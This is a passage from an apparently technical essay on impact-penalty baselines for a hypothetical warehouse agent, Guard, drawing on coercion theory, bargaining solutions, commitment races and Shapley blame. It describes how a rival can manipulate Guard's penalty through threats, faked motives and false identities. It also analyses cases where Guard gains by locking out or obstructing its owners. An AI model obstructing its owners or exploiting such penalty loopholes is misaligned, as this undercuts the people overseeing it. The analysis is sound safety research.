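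He introduces altered worlds with a game in which a player adds the throws of a green die and a red die. In the altered version, the red die has a 6 on every side. An agent planning in that world would bet on a total of at least seven and expect to win every time. With the real dice, it would win 21 times in 36. It may know this, because it still has an accurate model, but it doesn't use that model to choose the bet.

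Guard's designers could have it plan against a fictional Rival that always tries to take four machines and never repaints or wipes any, whatever Guard does. Guard would then score +1 for blocking and −1 for the errand that wipes three machines. It would block even if the real Rival had come for eight, because the fictional one tries to take only four. This works like a cap on the baseline and doesn't require deceiving Guard about Rival's real plans.

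The designers would need to know less about Rival's intentions than with the other methods, but they would still have to find and replace the part of Guard's learned model that represents Rival. They would also have to guess what a raid looks like. If they left raids out, Guard would earn nothing for blocking one, and if they wrote in a raid through the front door, Guard might not plan for one through the roof. The real Rival can still carry out its threats. If it has threatened to smash six machines after a block, Guard blocks without considering the threat, and the owners may lose all six.

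## Baselines that discount threats

Holtman's fictional Rival behaves the same way whatever Guard does. Designers could instead base the comparison on how the real Rival would behave if it could not influence anyone with promises or threats. The comparison would then include a plan to steal machines, but not a promise to repaint them after a failed raid. Philosophers, lawyers and game theorists have all tried to make this distinction for human threats.

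### Better or worse than what

Threats and offers can have the same form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* illustrates this with "Your money or your life," which could come from a robber or from a company selling the only cure for a disease. The difference is that refusing a threat leaves someone worse off than a baseline, whereas refusing an offer does not.

In an influential 1969 article, Robert Nozick took the baseline to be the "normal or natural or expected course of events". One of his own examples shows a problem with this definition. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason, then one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. Because the owner's past beatings have made being beaten the baseline, the slave can only gain from the proposal, so it counts as an offer rather than a threat.

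An inaction baseline has the same weakness because it is a forecast. If Rival has stolen a machine every Monday for a month, Guard's baseline already includes next Monday's theft, regardless of how the thefts began.

Nozick's solution was to add a second baseline, the course of events that morality requires. When the two baselines differ, he uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, which has no beatings, so the proposal is a threat. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands a disagreeable task as well. Morality presumably requires him to sell no drugs, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so this is also a threat.

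Alan Wertheimer relied on the moral baseline alone. On his account, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave people worse off than they ought to be, and it coerces them if they also have no reasonable choice but to give in. In *Coercion*, Kiener gives a counterexample from critics of such views, in which a police officer says "drop the gun or I will shoot". The officer may have every right to shoot, but the threat still seems coercive.

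A moral baseline would work well in the warehouse. Nobody ought to steal, so all ten machines stay where they are in the comparison world. Blocking a raid on eight machines then scores the full 5, and standing aside scores −8. But Guard would lose points whenever anyone neglected a duty, which would give it a reason to police its owners' staff. Its designers would also need a full account of what duties people owe to one another.

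Harry Frankfurt objected to Nozick's test because a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than usual but is only making them a worse offer. According to *Coercion* (2026), an ethics course handout, Frankfurt compared the proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. The slave owner's proposal is a threat because there would be no beatings without him, while the merchant's new price is an offer because customers would have nothing from his shop without him.

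This subtraction test has trouble with people who exploit a danger they didn't create. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* gives the example of a bystander who will pull a drowning child out of a pond only for $1,000. The child would drown without the bystander, so the test counts the demand as an offer, though it seems like blackmail. Frankfurt therefore added that withholding a benefit is a threat if the recipient badly needs it, cannot readily get it elsewhere and faces an unfair price. Zimmerman challenges the last condition with the example of a donor who has supported a college for years and threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor has no duty to give and does nothing wrong by asking, but the threat is still coercive.

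Removing Rival from Guard's baseline would also remove anything useful that Rival does. If Rival's firm also delivers the staff's lunch, every lunch counts as a departure from the baseline. Guard then has a reason to turn the deliveries away, just as the agent in the sushi environment had a reason to stop the human from eating.

### Subtracting only the threat

*Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (Elhauge, 2016) keeps the proposer in the baseline and removes only the ability to threaten. A threat is contrived if the threatened act would not have happened in that baseline. If the act would have happened anyway, announcing it is an uncontrived warning. Elhauge, a law professor, developed the test for threats of otherwise lawful acts, such as cutting off a grant.

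One of his cases, from New Jersey in 1959, concerns a divorcing couple who had agreed to buy a new house. They threatened to complete the purchase and resell to someone chosen to hurt the builder's business unless the builder changed the contract. The threat was contrived, because considering only undesirable buyers would have lowered their price, and without the threat they would have sold to the highest bidder. If an undesirable buyer had offered 10% above the market price, telling the builder would have been a warning. If such a buyer already had an even chance of winning, honestly stating those odds would also have been a warning, but promising to make the sale certain would not.

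A numerical example illustrates Elhauge's case for the test. Suppose a contract is worth 10 each to a supplier and its customer. The supplier threatens to stop deliveries unless the customer agrees to a higher price. The higher price would change the values to 13 for the supplier and 7 for the customer, while stopping deliveries would reduce them to 4 and 2. If courts refuse to enforce agreements that result from such threats, the supplier gains nothing by making one. It delivers, because 10 is more than 4, and the customer keeps its 10.

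Now suppose the supplier's costs have risen by 7. Delivering is now worth 3 to the supplier at the old price and 6 at the new one, while stopping is worth 4, so it really will stop unless the customer agrees to the new price. If a rule prevented the supplier from telling the customer this, the supplier would get 4 and the customer 2, when a new agreement would have given the supplier 6 and the customer 7.

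A contrived threat can still be credible. A supplier can withhold goods one day at a time, expecting the customer to give in before the losses mount. It may also have a reputation to protect, or take on debts beforehand so that breaking the contract becomes profitable. Elhauge's no-threat world leaves out these debts too, because the supplier would never have taken them on without the threat. Schelling's definition of a warning depends on the threatener's interests immediately before the threat. By then the supplier already has the debts, so its threat would count as a warning.

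Designers need to make the same correction to σ₀, the policy Rival would most want to follow once it could no longer influence Guard. Suppose Rival signed a contract last month that pays it to repaint machines after failed raids. It will want to repaint them even if Guard has already acted. Guard therefore has to base σ₀ on a hypothetical Rival that never had a reason to sign the contract.

Elhauge's test also treats motives differently from Nozick's. *Coercion* (2026), a handout on Nozick from the same ethics course, describes an employer who would truly rather close than deal with a union, and says so to influence the vote. It is debatable whether this is a threat on Nozick's approach. For Elhauge it is a warning, because the employer would close after a union victory whether or not it had said so. Elhauge's test suits an impact penalty because Guard can forecast what Rival would do without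 judging why Rival mentioned it.

The slave case is the hardest for this test. The owner would beat the slave anyway, so the proposal counts as a warning. Elhauge doesn't apply his test to acts that are illegal in themselves, but he argues more generally that banning warnings about immoral conduct only ensures that the conduct happens, and that it is better to punish the conduct more heavily. Guard's designers may have no way to punish Rival, and then an abusive routine stays in the baseline.

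### When players fight over the fallback

In bargaining theory, the baseline is what each player gets if the talks fail. A player with a better baseline gets a better deal, so each player has a reason to change it. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his earlier theory of bargaining to cover threats. Each player first chooses a threat that he must carry out if they don't agree. The two threats determine the baseline, and the players then divide what they gain by agreeing. If they can pay each other in money, they divide this gain equally.

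Suppose a farmer and a miller can earn 10 together, or 2 each if they part. The farmer can threaten to dam the stream, which would reduce his own payoff by 1 and the miller's by 7. The miller can threaten to close the road, which would reduce his own payoff by 1 and the farmer's by 3. If neither makes a threat, each ends up with 5. If both do, failing to agree would leave the farmer with −2 and the miller with −6. Agreeing gets them 18 more in total, which they split equally, so the farmer ends up with 7 and the miller with 3. The miller can't improve on this by dropping his threat, because the farmer would then get 8. The farmer gets 2 more than he would if neither could threaten, even though neither threat is carried out.

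The cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, gives the same result for two players who can pay each other, and it extends to larger groups. The farmer receives half of the 10 that the two could earn together, plus half of his advantage in a contest where each tries to beat the other by as much as possible. That advantage is −2 − (−6) = 4, so he gets 5 + 2 = 7.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by the forum writer Diffractor, shows how a player can profit from threats in bargaining. If he gains access to an act that he doesn't care about but the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid, he can demand $500 for not doing it. Both players therefore have a reason to keep inventing worse ways to hurt each other.

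Diffractor's first remedy was to require that each player's fallback be his best response to the other's. Once the talks have failed, damming the stream only loses the farmer a point, so he wouldn't do it. The miller wouldn't close the road either, and they share the 10 equally again. But many games have several such fallbacks and no obvious way to choose among them. A commenter added that players would have a reason to change their own preferences before bargaining, so that they actually want to hurt the other side.

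Diffractor then proposed the ROSE value, short for Random-Order Surplus Extraction. For two players, Alice and Bob, it averages the results of two imaginary games. In one, Alice moves first and assumes that Bob will respond in whatever way pays him best. She then pays him just enough to choose the response with the largest total instead. If she makes move x and Bob's possible responses are y, the most she can extract is

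S_A(x) = max_y [U_A(x, y) + U_B(x, y)] − max_y U_B(x, y)

where U_A and U_B are their payoffs. In the other game, Bob moves first and does the same to Alice. In both games, the second player claims whatever is left of the largest total they could achieve together.

Suppose Bob has two responses. One gives Alice 5 and Bob 3, and the other gives Alice 0 and Bob 6. The largest total is 8 and Bob's best payoff is 6, so Alice can extract the difference, 2. If she also presses a button that lowers Bob's payoff by 1,000 whatever he does, both figures fall by 1,000 and she can still extract only 2. Diffractor proved a general version of this, called threat resistance. If every player is given buttons that lower other players' payoffs, whatever those players do, and can press them without lowering their own, everyone's ROSE value stays the same.

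The result does not cover harm that depends on how Bob responds. If Alice can ruin only the response that gives Bob 6, his best payoff falls to 3 while the largest total stays at 8. She can then extract 5, and her ROSE value rises from 2 to 3.5. Diffractor acknowledged that such conditional threats still benefit the person making them, but pointed out that the gain depends on what Alice gets from the threat and not on how badly it would hurt Bob. Making the ruin a thousand times worse would bring her nothing more. This improves on the CoCo value, but Rival's promise to repaint machines if Guard blocks is a conditional threat of this kind.

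In a comment on the proposal, Diffractor announced a version that would resist conditional threats, then found that it didn't. Diffractor then reported another version that provably does, with much work still to do. Diffractor's later posts, which include a series on decision theory and some work on robust optimisation, apparently don't describe that version in full.

Other work aims to limit the damage when threats fail. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, studies changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The rough idea is to make conflict less harmful but bargain as if it were as harmful as before, so the agents don't have to agree on what is fair. Under such a rule, Rival might carry out its threats in a harmless way, but Guard would give in to them as often as before.

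### Telling extortion from trade

In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Armstrong tried to define extortion by its payoffs. The extorter can leave things at a default or make a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists, and if the victim resists, the extorter carries out the threat or backs down. For this to be extortion:

- the extorter likes surrender best, but the victim likes it less than the default;
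- carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than either backing down or the default;
- carrying out the threat is also worse for the victim than the default.

Without the last condition, ordinary haggling would qualify, since each side threatens to walk away. Armstrong later wrote, in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, that extortion differs from a trade offer in little besides the default point. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also says that the two have the same payoff structure, because paying the extorter leaves both sides better off than the worst case.

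Threats are hard to identify because people disagree about the default. When firefighters go on strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of endangering the public. Participants in the discussion of Armstrong's post also considered a photographer who sells pictures of an adulterous couple back to them. This is blackmail if he followed them, but perhaps not if they walked into a picture he was taking of something else and he charges a reasonable fee to suppress it.

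One commenter suggested looking at reputation instead. A proposal is extortion if its target would be better off with a reputation for refusing, and trade if the target would be better off with a reputation for accepting. The commenter also suggested defining the default as what the proposer would have done if he had thought no deal was possible, which is close to Elhauge's test. Armstrong thought this a good definition, but warned that it could be hard to evaluate honestly. It still seems the most useful idea to come out of the debate, because it depends on how the proposer would have behaved rather than on which norms apply.

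### Never rewarding threats

The reputation test also suggests accepting good trades and never rewarding threats. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that an agent gains from being able to respond to offers that benefit both sides, but not from being able to respond to threats. He points out that nobody can profit by threatening a rock, because it can't respond. He argues that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, unless it meets someone willing to take a loss to punish it for how it makes decisions.

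But Rival can also be unresponsive, like a rock. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that agents who care about consequences have a motive to commit themselves as soon as possible, and so perhaps before they have thought carefully, to influence others who may be learning about them. If Rival irrevocably commits to a threat before Guard's designers choose a policy, a policy of refusing will come too late to prevent the threat. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* adds that whatever reason a target has to ignore the threatener's strategy, the threatener has a similar reason to ignore the target's.

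One response to early commitments is to give in only some of the time, which makes them unprofitable. Suppose one player proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. If the proposer insists on keeping $6, the other accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than the $5 he would get from an equal split, no matter when he committed. This removes the reason for such commitments, provided the proposer considers the other player's policy before committing.

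The same method would let Guard give way occasionally. An honest Rival no longer gains by threatening to repaint two machines once Guard blocks more than two thirds of the time. But a bluffing Rival loses nothing when Guard blocks, so bluffing is worthwhile if there is any chance that Guard will give way. Guard should ignore threats to repaint machines, since its owners don't care about paint. A threat to smash six machines is harder to ignore, because a Rival that has already committed itself will smash them.

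Designers can at least publish Guard's policy before switching Guard on, so that later opponents see the policy before they commit themselves. Another proposal is to require a delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that each side can see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. By the proposal's own account, the delay could start new races.

### Applying the no-threat baseline to Guard

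To ignore threats when it calculates its impact, Guard can replace Rival's announced policy σ with σ₀, corrected to exclude anything Rival did earlier in order to influence Guard:

U(a) = r(a, σ(a)) − β · d(w(a, σ₀(a)); w(no-op, σ₀(no-op)))

The policy σ₀ has to appear on both sides of the semicolon. Rival can use a promise about what it will do if Guard acts as well as a promise about what it will do if Guard stays idle. With β at 1, the scores are:

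| What Guard does | Ordinary inaction baseline | No-threat baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks a raid on four, after which Rival has promised to repaint three others | −2 | +1 |
| Blocks a raid that Rival enlarged from four to eight only to deter Guard | −3 | +1 |
| Blocks a raid on eight by a Rival that wants all eight | −3 | −3 |
| Wipes three machines that Rival has promised to wipe, but otherwise wouldn't | +2 | −1 |
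| Wipes three machines that Rival was going to wipe anyway | +2 | +2 |
| Runs a noisy errand, after which a neighbour smashes three machines | −1 | −1 |
| Blocks a raid on four, after which the owners move three others to safety | −2 | −2 |

The no-threat baseline also resolves one of the earlier cases in which Guard and Rival try to predict each other. If Rival wants only four machines, it would take four from an idle Guard, even if it considers taking six to make blocking look too disruptive. Guard therefore compares blocking with the loss of four machines and decides to block.

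This approach handles the neighbour's case better than Turner's method of holding other people's behaviour fixed, under which Guard ran the noisy errand for +2. The neighbour isn't trying to influence Guard and would smash the machines even if he could never have threatened to, so the damage counts against Guard. Guard also can't escape the penalty by threatening a technician into wiping the machines, because she would really give in to the threat and would have left the machines alone without it.

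This method has a corresponding disadvantage in the owners' case. Their decision to move three machines is also sincere, so it adds to the penalty, and Guard again has a reason to lock them out before it blocks the raid. Turner's method removed that reason. Both methods fail if Rival has committed itself to smashing six machines after a block. Neither penalty includes the smashed machines, so Guard blocks the raid to save four.

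### Attacks, habits and hidden motives

A no-threat baseline can't help when Rival attacks to gain something from the attack itself. A Rival that needs eight machines would raid the warehouse even if it didn't know Guard existed, so Guard still scores −3 for blocking it and stays idle. The baseline also doesn't help with machines that Rival has already taken, since a completed theft doesn't depend on a promise. And if Rival was really going to wipe three machines, Guard can still wipe them first without penalty.

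Rival can also form a habit in advance so that a threat looks like ordinary behaviour. Suppose it repaints two machines after each of five failed raids, losing 10 points in all. If Guard concludes that Rival simply likes to repaint machines, it adds two machines to its forecast of what follows a block. Blocking the next raid then scores 5 − 6 = −1. Rival takes four machines in each later raid, so after three it has more than recovered its losses. In principle the habit is contrived, because Rival wouldn't have formed it if it couldn't influence Guard, but Guard has to infer this from a record in which Rival repainted machines after every failed raid.

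Some habits may have no scheming behind them. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one participant imagined that photographers can't make a living unless they hang around places where lovers meet, so the others change jobs. The remaining photographers happen to work in those places and never set out to blackmail anyone. They might keep working there for a while even if blackmail became impossible. Similarly, if thieves who enjoy repainting machines succeed more often against agents like Guard, they may become the most common kind of thief. Each one would pass a test of what he would have done without threats, although threats explain why there are so many of them.

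When Guard doesn't know Rival's motives, it has to estimate them. The errand that wipes three machines is worth running if Guard thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that Rival would wipe them even if doing so couldn't influence Guard. The threshold was the same when Guard had only Rival's word to rely on. Rival now has to supply a believable motive as well as a promise it will never have to keep, but it could invent the motive, such as a customer who wants blank machines.

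Contract law faces a similar difficulty with anger, which people can fake or work up. Elhauge explains that courts therefore look for an objective reason or a concrete benefit behind a threatened act, even though this treats some sincere warnings as contrived. Guard's designers could likewise leave out any act that brings the other agent no material benefit. This mistake would do no harm with a vandal who smashes machines for fun, because Guard would treat the machines as safe by default and score the full 5 for protecting them. But the angry neighbour also gains nothing material. If Guard left out his reaction, it would run the noisy errand for +2, and he would smash three machines.

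## Whether any baseline can resist manipulation

If designers leave the neighbour's anger out of the comparison, Guard can provoke him without penalty. If they include it, Rival can pretend to be just as angry. The other baselines have similar problems, which suggests a common cause.

### The dilemma

No published theorem seems to settle whether an impact baseline can resist manipulation. The argument here is a reconstruction from the warehouse cases, with three premises:

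1. Guard's penalty for an act depends only on the world that results and on the baseline.
2. If the baseline depends on what other agents would do after a no-op, any of them can change the penalty by changing that plan alone, even when the act would have exactly the same result.
3. If the baseline doesn't depend on those plans, Guard gets the same penalty for damage that would have happened anyway as for identical damage that it provoked.

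Suppose the baseline does depend on what Rival would do to an idle Guard. If Guard blocks a raid, all ten machines stay in place whether Rival planned to take four or eight. But blocking scores +1 if Rival planned to take four and −3 if it planned to take eight. Rival can therefore stop Guard from blocking by planning the larger raid, even though this doesn't change what a block would achieve.

Now suppose the baseline doesn't depend on such plans. Guard runs its noisy errand, and at noon the neighbour smashes three machines, either because the noise enraged him or because he was going to do it anyway. The outcome and the baseline are the same in both cases, so the penalty must be the same too. The starting-state baseline gives a penalty of 3, which penalizes Guard even for damage the neighbour would have done anyway. Turner's construction holds the neighbour's behaviour fixed and gives 0,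 even if Guard provoked him. A penalty of 1.5 would be off by 1.5 in either case.

The no-threat baseline also depends on what others would do if Guard stayed idle, so Rival can still change the penalty by faking a motive.

A baseline can resist promises about what happens if Guard stays idle, but only by giving up the information needed to tell damage Guard caused from damage that would have happened anyway. Promises about what happens if Guard acts change the real outcome, so they can raise the penalty under any baseline that counts other people's reactions.

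The closest published proofs are about responsibility. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021) score how much each member of a group contributed to a bad outcome. They found that plausible rules for the lowest acceptable score conflict with plausible rules for the highest, and they offer one measure that satisfies each set of rules. Guard's designers face a similar choice between penalizing it too much and too little.

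Naumov and Tao (2025) proved in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* that two agents can avoid sharing responsibility for a decision only if one of them makes it alone, and that larger groups have to elect someone to decide alone. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) calls this arrangement an elected dictatorship and finds that it is the only way to ensure that some individual is always responsible when everyone has perfect information. The owners could give one agent sole authority over the machines, but Rival wouldn't have to respect that authority.

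### When a changed penalty changes what Guard does

Rival's power over the penalty matters only if commitments are cheap, Guard believes them, and the penalty decides what Guard does.

Software can make commitments easy to make. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models players who can publish programs that act for them and that they cannot later override. Being able to publish first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always publish an empty program. In an example from *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023), one player decides whether to hand over a coin, and the other can then trigger nuclear annihilation. The second player would not destroy the world over a coin, so the first player keeps it. But if the second player has already published a program that retaliates automatically, the first player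 hands over the coin.

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game resilient if such commitments, made in any order, leave its equilibria unchanged. Guard's game isn't resilient. Without commitments, Guard blocks the raid on four machines, but if Rival can first commit to repainting two other machines after a block, Guard stays idle.

Some games are resilient, though. Landis and Schwartzbach compared two escrow schemes that hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. In one, a seller can publish a program that forces the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that arrived, which makes the buyer lose a deposit. The other is immune. Checking whether a game is resilient is computationally hard in general but quick for two-player games with perfect information.

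Guard's designers couldn't apply that quick check directly. In an ordinary game, each ending has a fixed payoff, but Guard's score for blocking also depends on what Rival would have done if Guard had stayed idle. The designers would have to recalculate Guard's payoffs for every program Rival might publish.

Designers have more control over what Guard believes. They could tell it to treat damage as inevitable only when it is at least 95% sure that someone else would cause it. A promise alone to wipe three machines would then rarely justify the errand. But a binding contract written as a program on a public blockchain could meet the standard, because anyone can inspect it, provided that it can detect when Guard is idle.

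Designers can also raise the reward for blocking so that the penalty has less influence on whether Guard acts defensively, but this doesn't protect against harmful errands. The penalty is meant to stop acts whose reward is too small to justify the damage, and if Rival removes it, Guard will do them for any positive reward. Manipulating the penalty would have no effect if it never changed Guard's choices, but then the penalty would be useless.

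### Assuming the worst about other agents

Guard could calculate the penalty under every plausible response policy, instead of forecasting just one, and use the largest. Rival's promise to wipe three machines then no longer lowers the penalty for the errand, because Rival might plausibly leave the machines alone. The penalty stays at 3 and the errand scores −1.

Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, defend a similar principle for people. They hold someone who throws a stone at a window without knowing whether another person has already broken it fully responsible, because the throw might have made the difference. They use the term "dodging" for excusing oneself by citing beliefs about what others will do, and they don't accept such excuses. They acknowledge that their measures sometimes assign too much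 responsibility and found no measure that clearly outperformed the rest.

The same caution undermines Guard's defences if rescues count as impact. As long as a raid on eight machines is plausible, even if Rival never announces one, blocking a raid on four scores 5 − 8 = −3.

Counting only losses fixes this, since blocking a raid makes none of the machines worse off. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* uses this kind of calculation for irreversible actions. It compares each action with a safe default under every model of the world the contract allows, and charges for the largest increase in risk. But if Rival might plausibly smash six machines after a block, blocking always scores −1, even if Rival has made no threat.

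The result therefore depends on which policies count as plausible. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) gives a precise way to limit them. The method first finds the best policies each agent could follow if it were alone, then the combination of those policies that is worst for a given agent. This would exclude smashing machines out of spite for a thief who only wants machines. The method works when designers know every agent's task, but they don't know Rival's. If they infer it from Rival's behaviour, Rival can mislead them with the same false motives that defeat the no-threat baseline.

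### Hiding the baseline or choosing it at random

Rival can't tailor a promise to a baseline it doesn't know. If the designers secretly choose between the starting-state baseline and the initial inaction baseline, and tell Guard only the odds, Guard weights the two penalties by those odds. With even odds, the errand that Rival has promised to run scores 2 − 1.5 = +0.5 for Guard, so Guard still runs it. Guard refuses only if the probability of the starting-state baseline is above 2/3.

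Guard also starts to obstruct its owners at those odds. Suppose they decide to sell three machines and the probability of the starting-state baseline is 0.7. If the sale goes ahead, Guard expects to lose 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points. If Guard prevents it, it expects to lose 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, plus any penalty for the means it uses. It gains from obstructing the sale whenever the probability is above 1/2, lower than the 2/3 needed to resist Rival. Secrecy doesn't change this calculation, and it prevents the owners from predicting what Guard will do.

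*A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* (Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues, 2019) proposes a scheme for electricity markets that uses randomness differently. Customers report their own baselines. When power is scarce, the operator picks some of them at random and pays them for using less than they reported. The others pay a penalty if their actual use differs from their report.

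Suppose the reward is 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the penalty is 5 cents times the square of the difference in kilowatt-hours. If the customer's actual use stays the same and the operator picks the customer half the time, the customer's best overstatement is 0.5 kilowatt-hours. If the operator picks the customer a tenth of the time, the best overstatement is about 0.06 kilowatt-hours.

*Limiting gaming opportunities on incentive-based demand response programs* (Vuelvas, Ruiz and Gruosso, 2018) also uses the probability of being picked to bring reports close to the truth. *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues, 2017) goes further, proving that if customers also report how much they value extra electricity, honesty can be each customer's best policy whatever the others do.

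Guard could copy the random test by standing idle in one raid out of ten and watching what Rival does. This would expose some bluffs, but if each raid is for four machines, Guard would lose an average of 0.4 machines per raid. A Rival that is willing to keep its promises would also pass every test. The market schemes work because customers have signed up and the operator can charge them for a false report, but Rival hasn't signed up to anything.

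### Comparing with permitted conduct

Designers could write rules for what other agents may do and build the baseline from a world where everyone follows them. The rules would let Rival drive past the warehouse or deliver lunch there, but not take or wipe the machines. Blocking a raid of any size then scores 5, as it does with a moral baseline. The errand scores −1 even though Rival has promised to wipe three machines. If the rules also apply to the past, Guard can retake machines that Rival stole before switch-on, provided the owners have records showing who held them.

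If Rival promises to repaint machines after Guard blocks it, that still adds to the penalty for blocking, because the paint would be part of the real outcome. But the promise wouldn't deter Guard here. Even if Rival repaints all six machines it isn't trying to take, Guard scores −1 by blocking and −4 by letting Rival take four machines.

Rival can still manipulate the baseline through acts the rules allow. Suppose three of the machines are on loan from Rival's firm, which may lawfully wipe them at any time, although the owners keep valuable work on them. Rival promises to wipe them if Guard stays idle. The rules permit this, so the wiping enters the baseline, and the errand scores +2 again. Designers could forbid acts that serve only to influence Guard, but they would have to judge motives. If they instead left all of Rival's choices out of the baseline, Guard would object to the lunch deliveries.

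The rules also bring back the value judgements that impact penalties were meant to avoid. In the comments on Krakovna's post, a reader asked whether a baseline should distinguish good defaults from bad ones. Krakovna answered that specifying what should happen usually requires human input about each environment, which impact measures generally try to avoid. Turner suggested comparing the agent with a simpler policy trained to represent normal behaviour, but someone would still have to decide which behaviour to train.

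An AI that cures cancer will also reduce hospitals' income and increase the population. As with the pink cars, exempting these acceptable effects requires a judgement about what people value, according to Arbital.

People disagree about such defaults even when the facts are clear. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital whose AI reads brain scans more accurately overall than doctors but misses an operable tumour that a doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what a doctor would have done, while the hospital compares it with what its best overall policy would have achieved. Although a page of rules may be enough for a warehouse, a general-purpose AI would need rules for disputes like this one.

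### Dividing the blame

The Shapley value, which Turner thought might lead to a better rule, averages what each player adds over every order in which the players could join. If there are m players and v(S) is the damage when only the group S acts, player i's share is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i, and the factorials give the proportion of orders in which exactly that group comes before i.

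*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the Shapley value to divide blame and justifies it with three requirements. The shares must add up to the whole group's blame, they mustn't depend on how the agents are named, and an agent that contributes more to every group mustn't receive less blame. Young showed in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) proves a similar result for decisions made over time.

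With one standby promise from Rival, Guard's share of three wiped machines is 1.5, as before, and the errand scores +0.5. If n agents make the same promise, Guard adds 3 only when it comes first, which happens in one of every n + 1 orders, so its share falls to 3/(n + 1). With five agents, the share is 0.5. To keep Guard from running the errand, designers would have to set β above 2(n + 1)/3. For five agents that is 4, and Rival could respond by recruiting a sixth.

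The same dilution happens when the damage needs everyone's help. If wiping the machines requires Guard's key and n others, Guard adds 3 only when it comes last, so its share is again 3/(n + 1). Rival could hold all the other keys under different names.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), who study payment for AI training data, prove in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* that no rule can give exact Shapley shares to every reported identity and also remove the incentive to use false names. Suppose two providers' datasets are worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each provider receives 1/2. If one provider splits its data between two accounts and all three parts are needed, each account receives 1/3. That provider now gets 2/3, and the honest provider's share falls to 1/3, just as Guard's share of the blame falls when Rival adds names. The smaller share hurts the honest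 provider, whereas it makes Guard more willing to do damage.

Splitting doesn't always work this way. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) gives an example in which a voter gains power by splitting into two identities but loses power by splitting into five. In both warehouse cases, though, every extra name lowers Guard's share.

Burnat and Davidson propose grouping identities that appear to belong together and calculating one share for each group. In tests on synthetic data, cheats who submitted copies or near-copies under several names received 1.74 times the honest payment with ordinary Shapley shares and 0.96 times with grouping. If the parts have nothing in common, the market can't link them by comparing their contents and needs other evidence, such as links between accounts. A fee for each identity also limits splitting. But one promise is enough to get Guard to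 run the errand, so the errand would still score +0.5 even if designers traced every accomplice back to Rival.

Shapley shares can also deter Guard from defending the warehouse if rescues count as impact. Suppose n raiders are each ready to take eight machines. Guard's block changes the result whenever at least one raider comes before it in the order, so its share is 8n/(n + 1). With one raider, its share is 4 and blocking scores +1, but with two, the share rises to about 5.3 and Guard stays idle.

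The dilution comes from requiring the shares to add up to the total. Heitzig and Hiller question that requirement with the example of two people who shoot a third at the same moment. On some views, each is more than half as responsible as a lone shooter would be. If designers penalized Guard the full 3 points however many accomplices were waiting, adding accomplices would not lower its penalty. But the designers would again be penalizing it for damage that was coming anyway.

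### Robots that share a penalty

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* describes a way to divide blame among cooperating robots that cause little or no harm separately but can cause harm together. For example, several robots carrying large shelves through a narrow corridor can block it for people.

Each robot first plans the best way to do its own task. A central monitor then calculates a joint penalty for the combined plans. To divide it, the monitor compares this penalty with the lowest one each robot could have achieved by changing only what it controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries. Robots that could have prevented more harm receive more of the penalty. The robots then replan, still putting their tasks ahead of avoiding side effects.

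In simulations of underwater sampling, a kitchen and a warehouse, the researchers' method reduced side effects more than the alternatives they tried. They also tested two real robots on a route where some side effects were unavoidable. The robots were in harmful states 40.33% of the time with no penalty, 38.86% with a simpler rule for assigning credit, and 10.33% with a version of the method that learned to predict penalties in new situations. The researchers didn't test Shapley shares, which they think would take too much computation for hundreds of robots.

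The method assumes that the monitor knows which side effects matter and that the robots cooperate, so none of them tries to mislead the monitor or shift its blame onto others. The method does resist a standby promise, because its comparison keeps the other robots' circumstances as they are. For example, if Rival hasn't wiped anything, Guard could have brought the damage down to zero.

But bystanders can still dilute Guard's blame, because the formula gives some blame even to robots that could not have prevented the harm. Suppose three wiped machines are the largest possible harm, Guard alone could have prevented it, and n others could not. Ignoring a tiny correction term, Guard's raw score is 3 and each bystander's is 1.5. After the monitor scales these to add up to 3, Guard's share is 6/(n + 2). With two bystanders it is 1.5. If Guard subtracted this share from its reward, the errand would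 score +0.5, even though neither bystander had promised anything. The formula suits a team that the designers chose, but not a warehouse where Rival can bring in as many robots as it likes.

### Limiting what the agent can use

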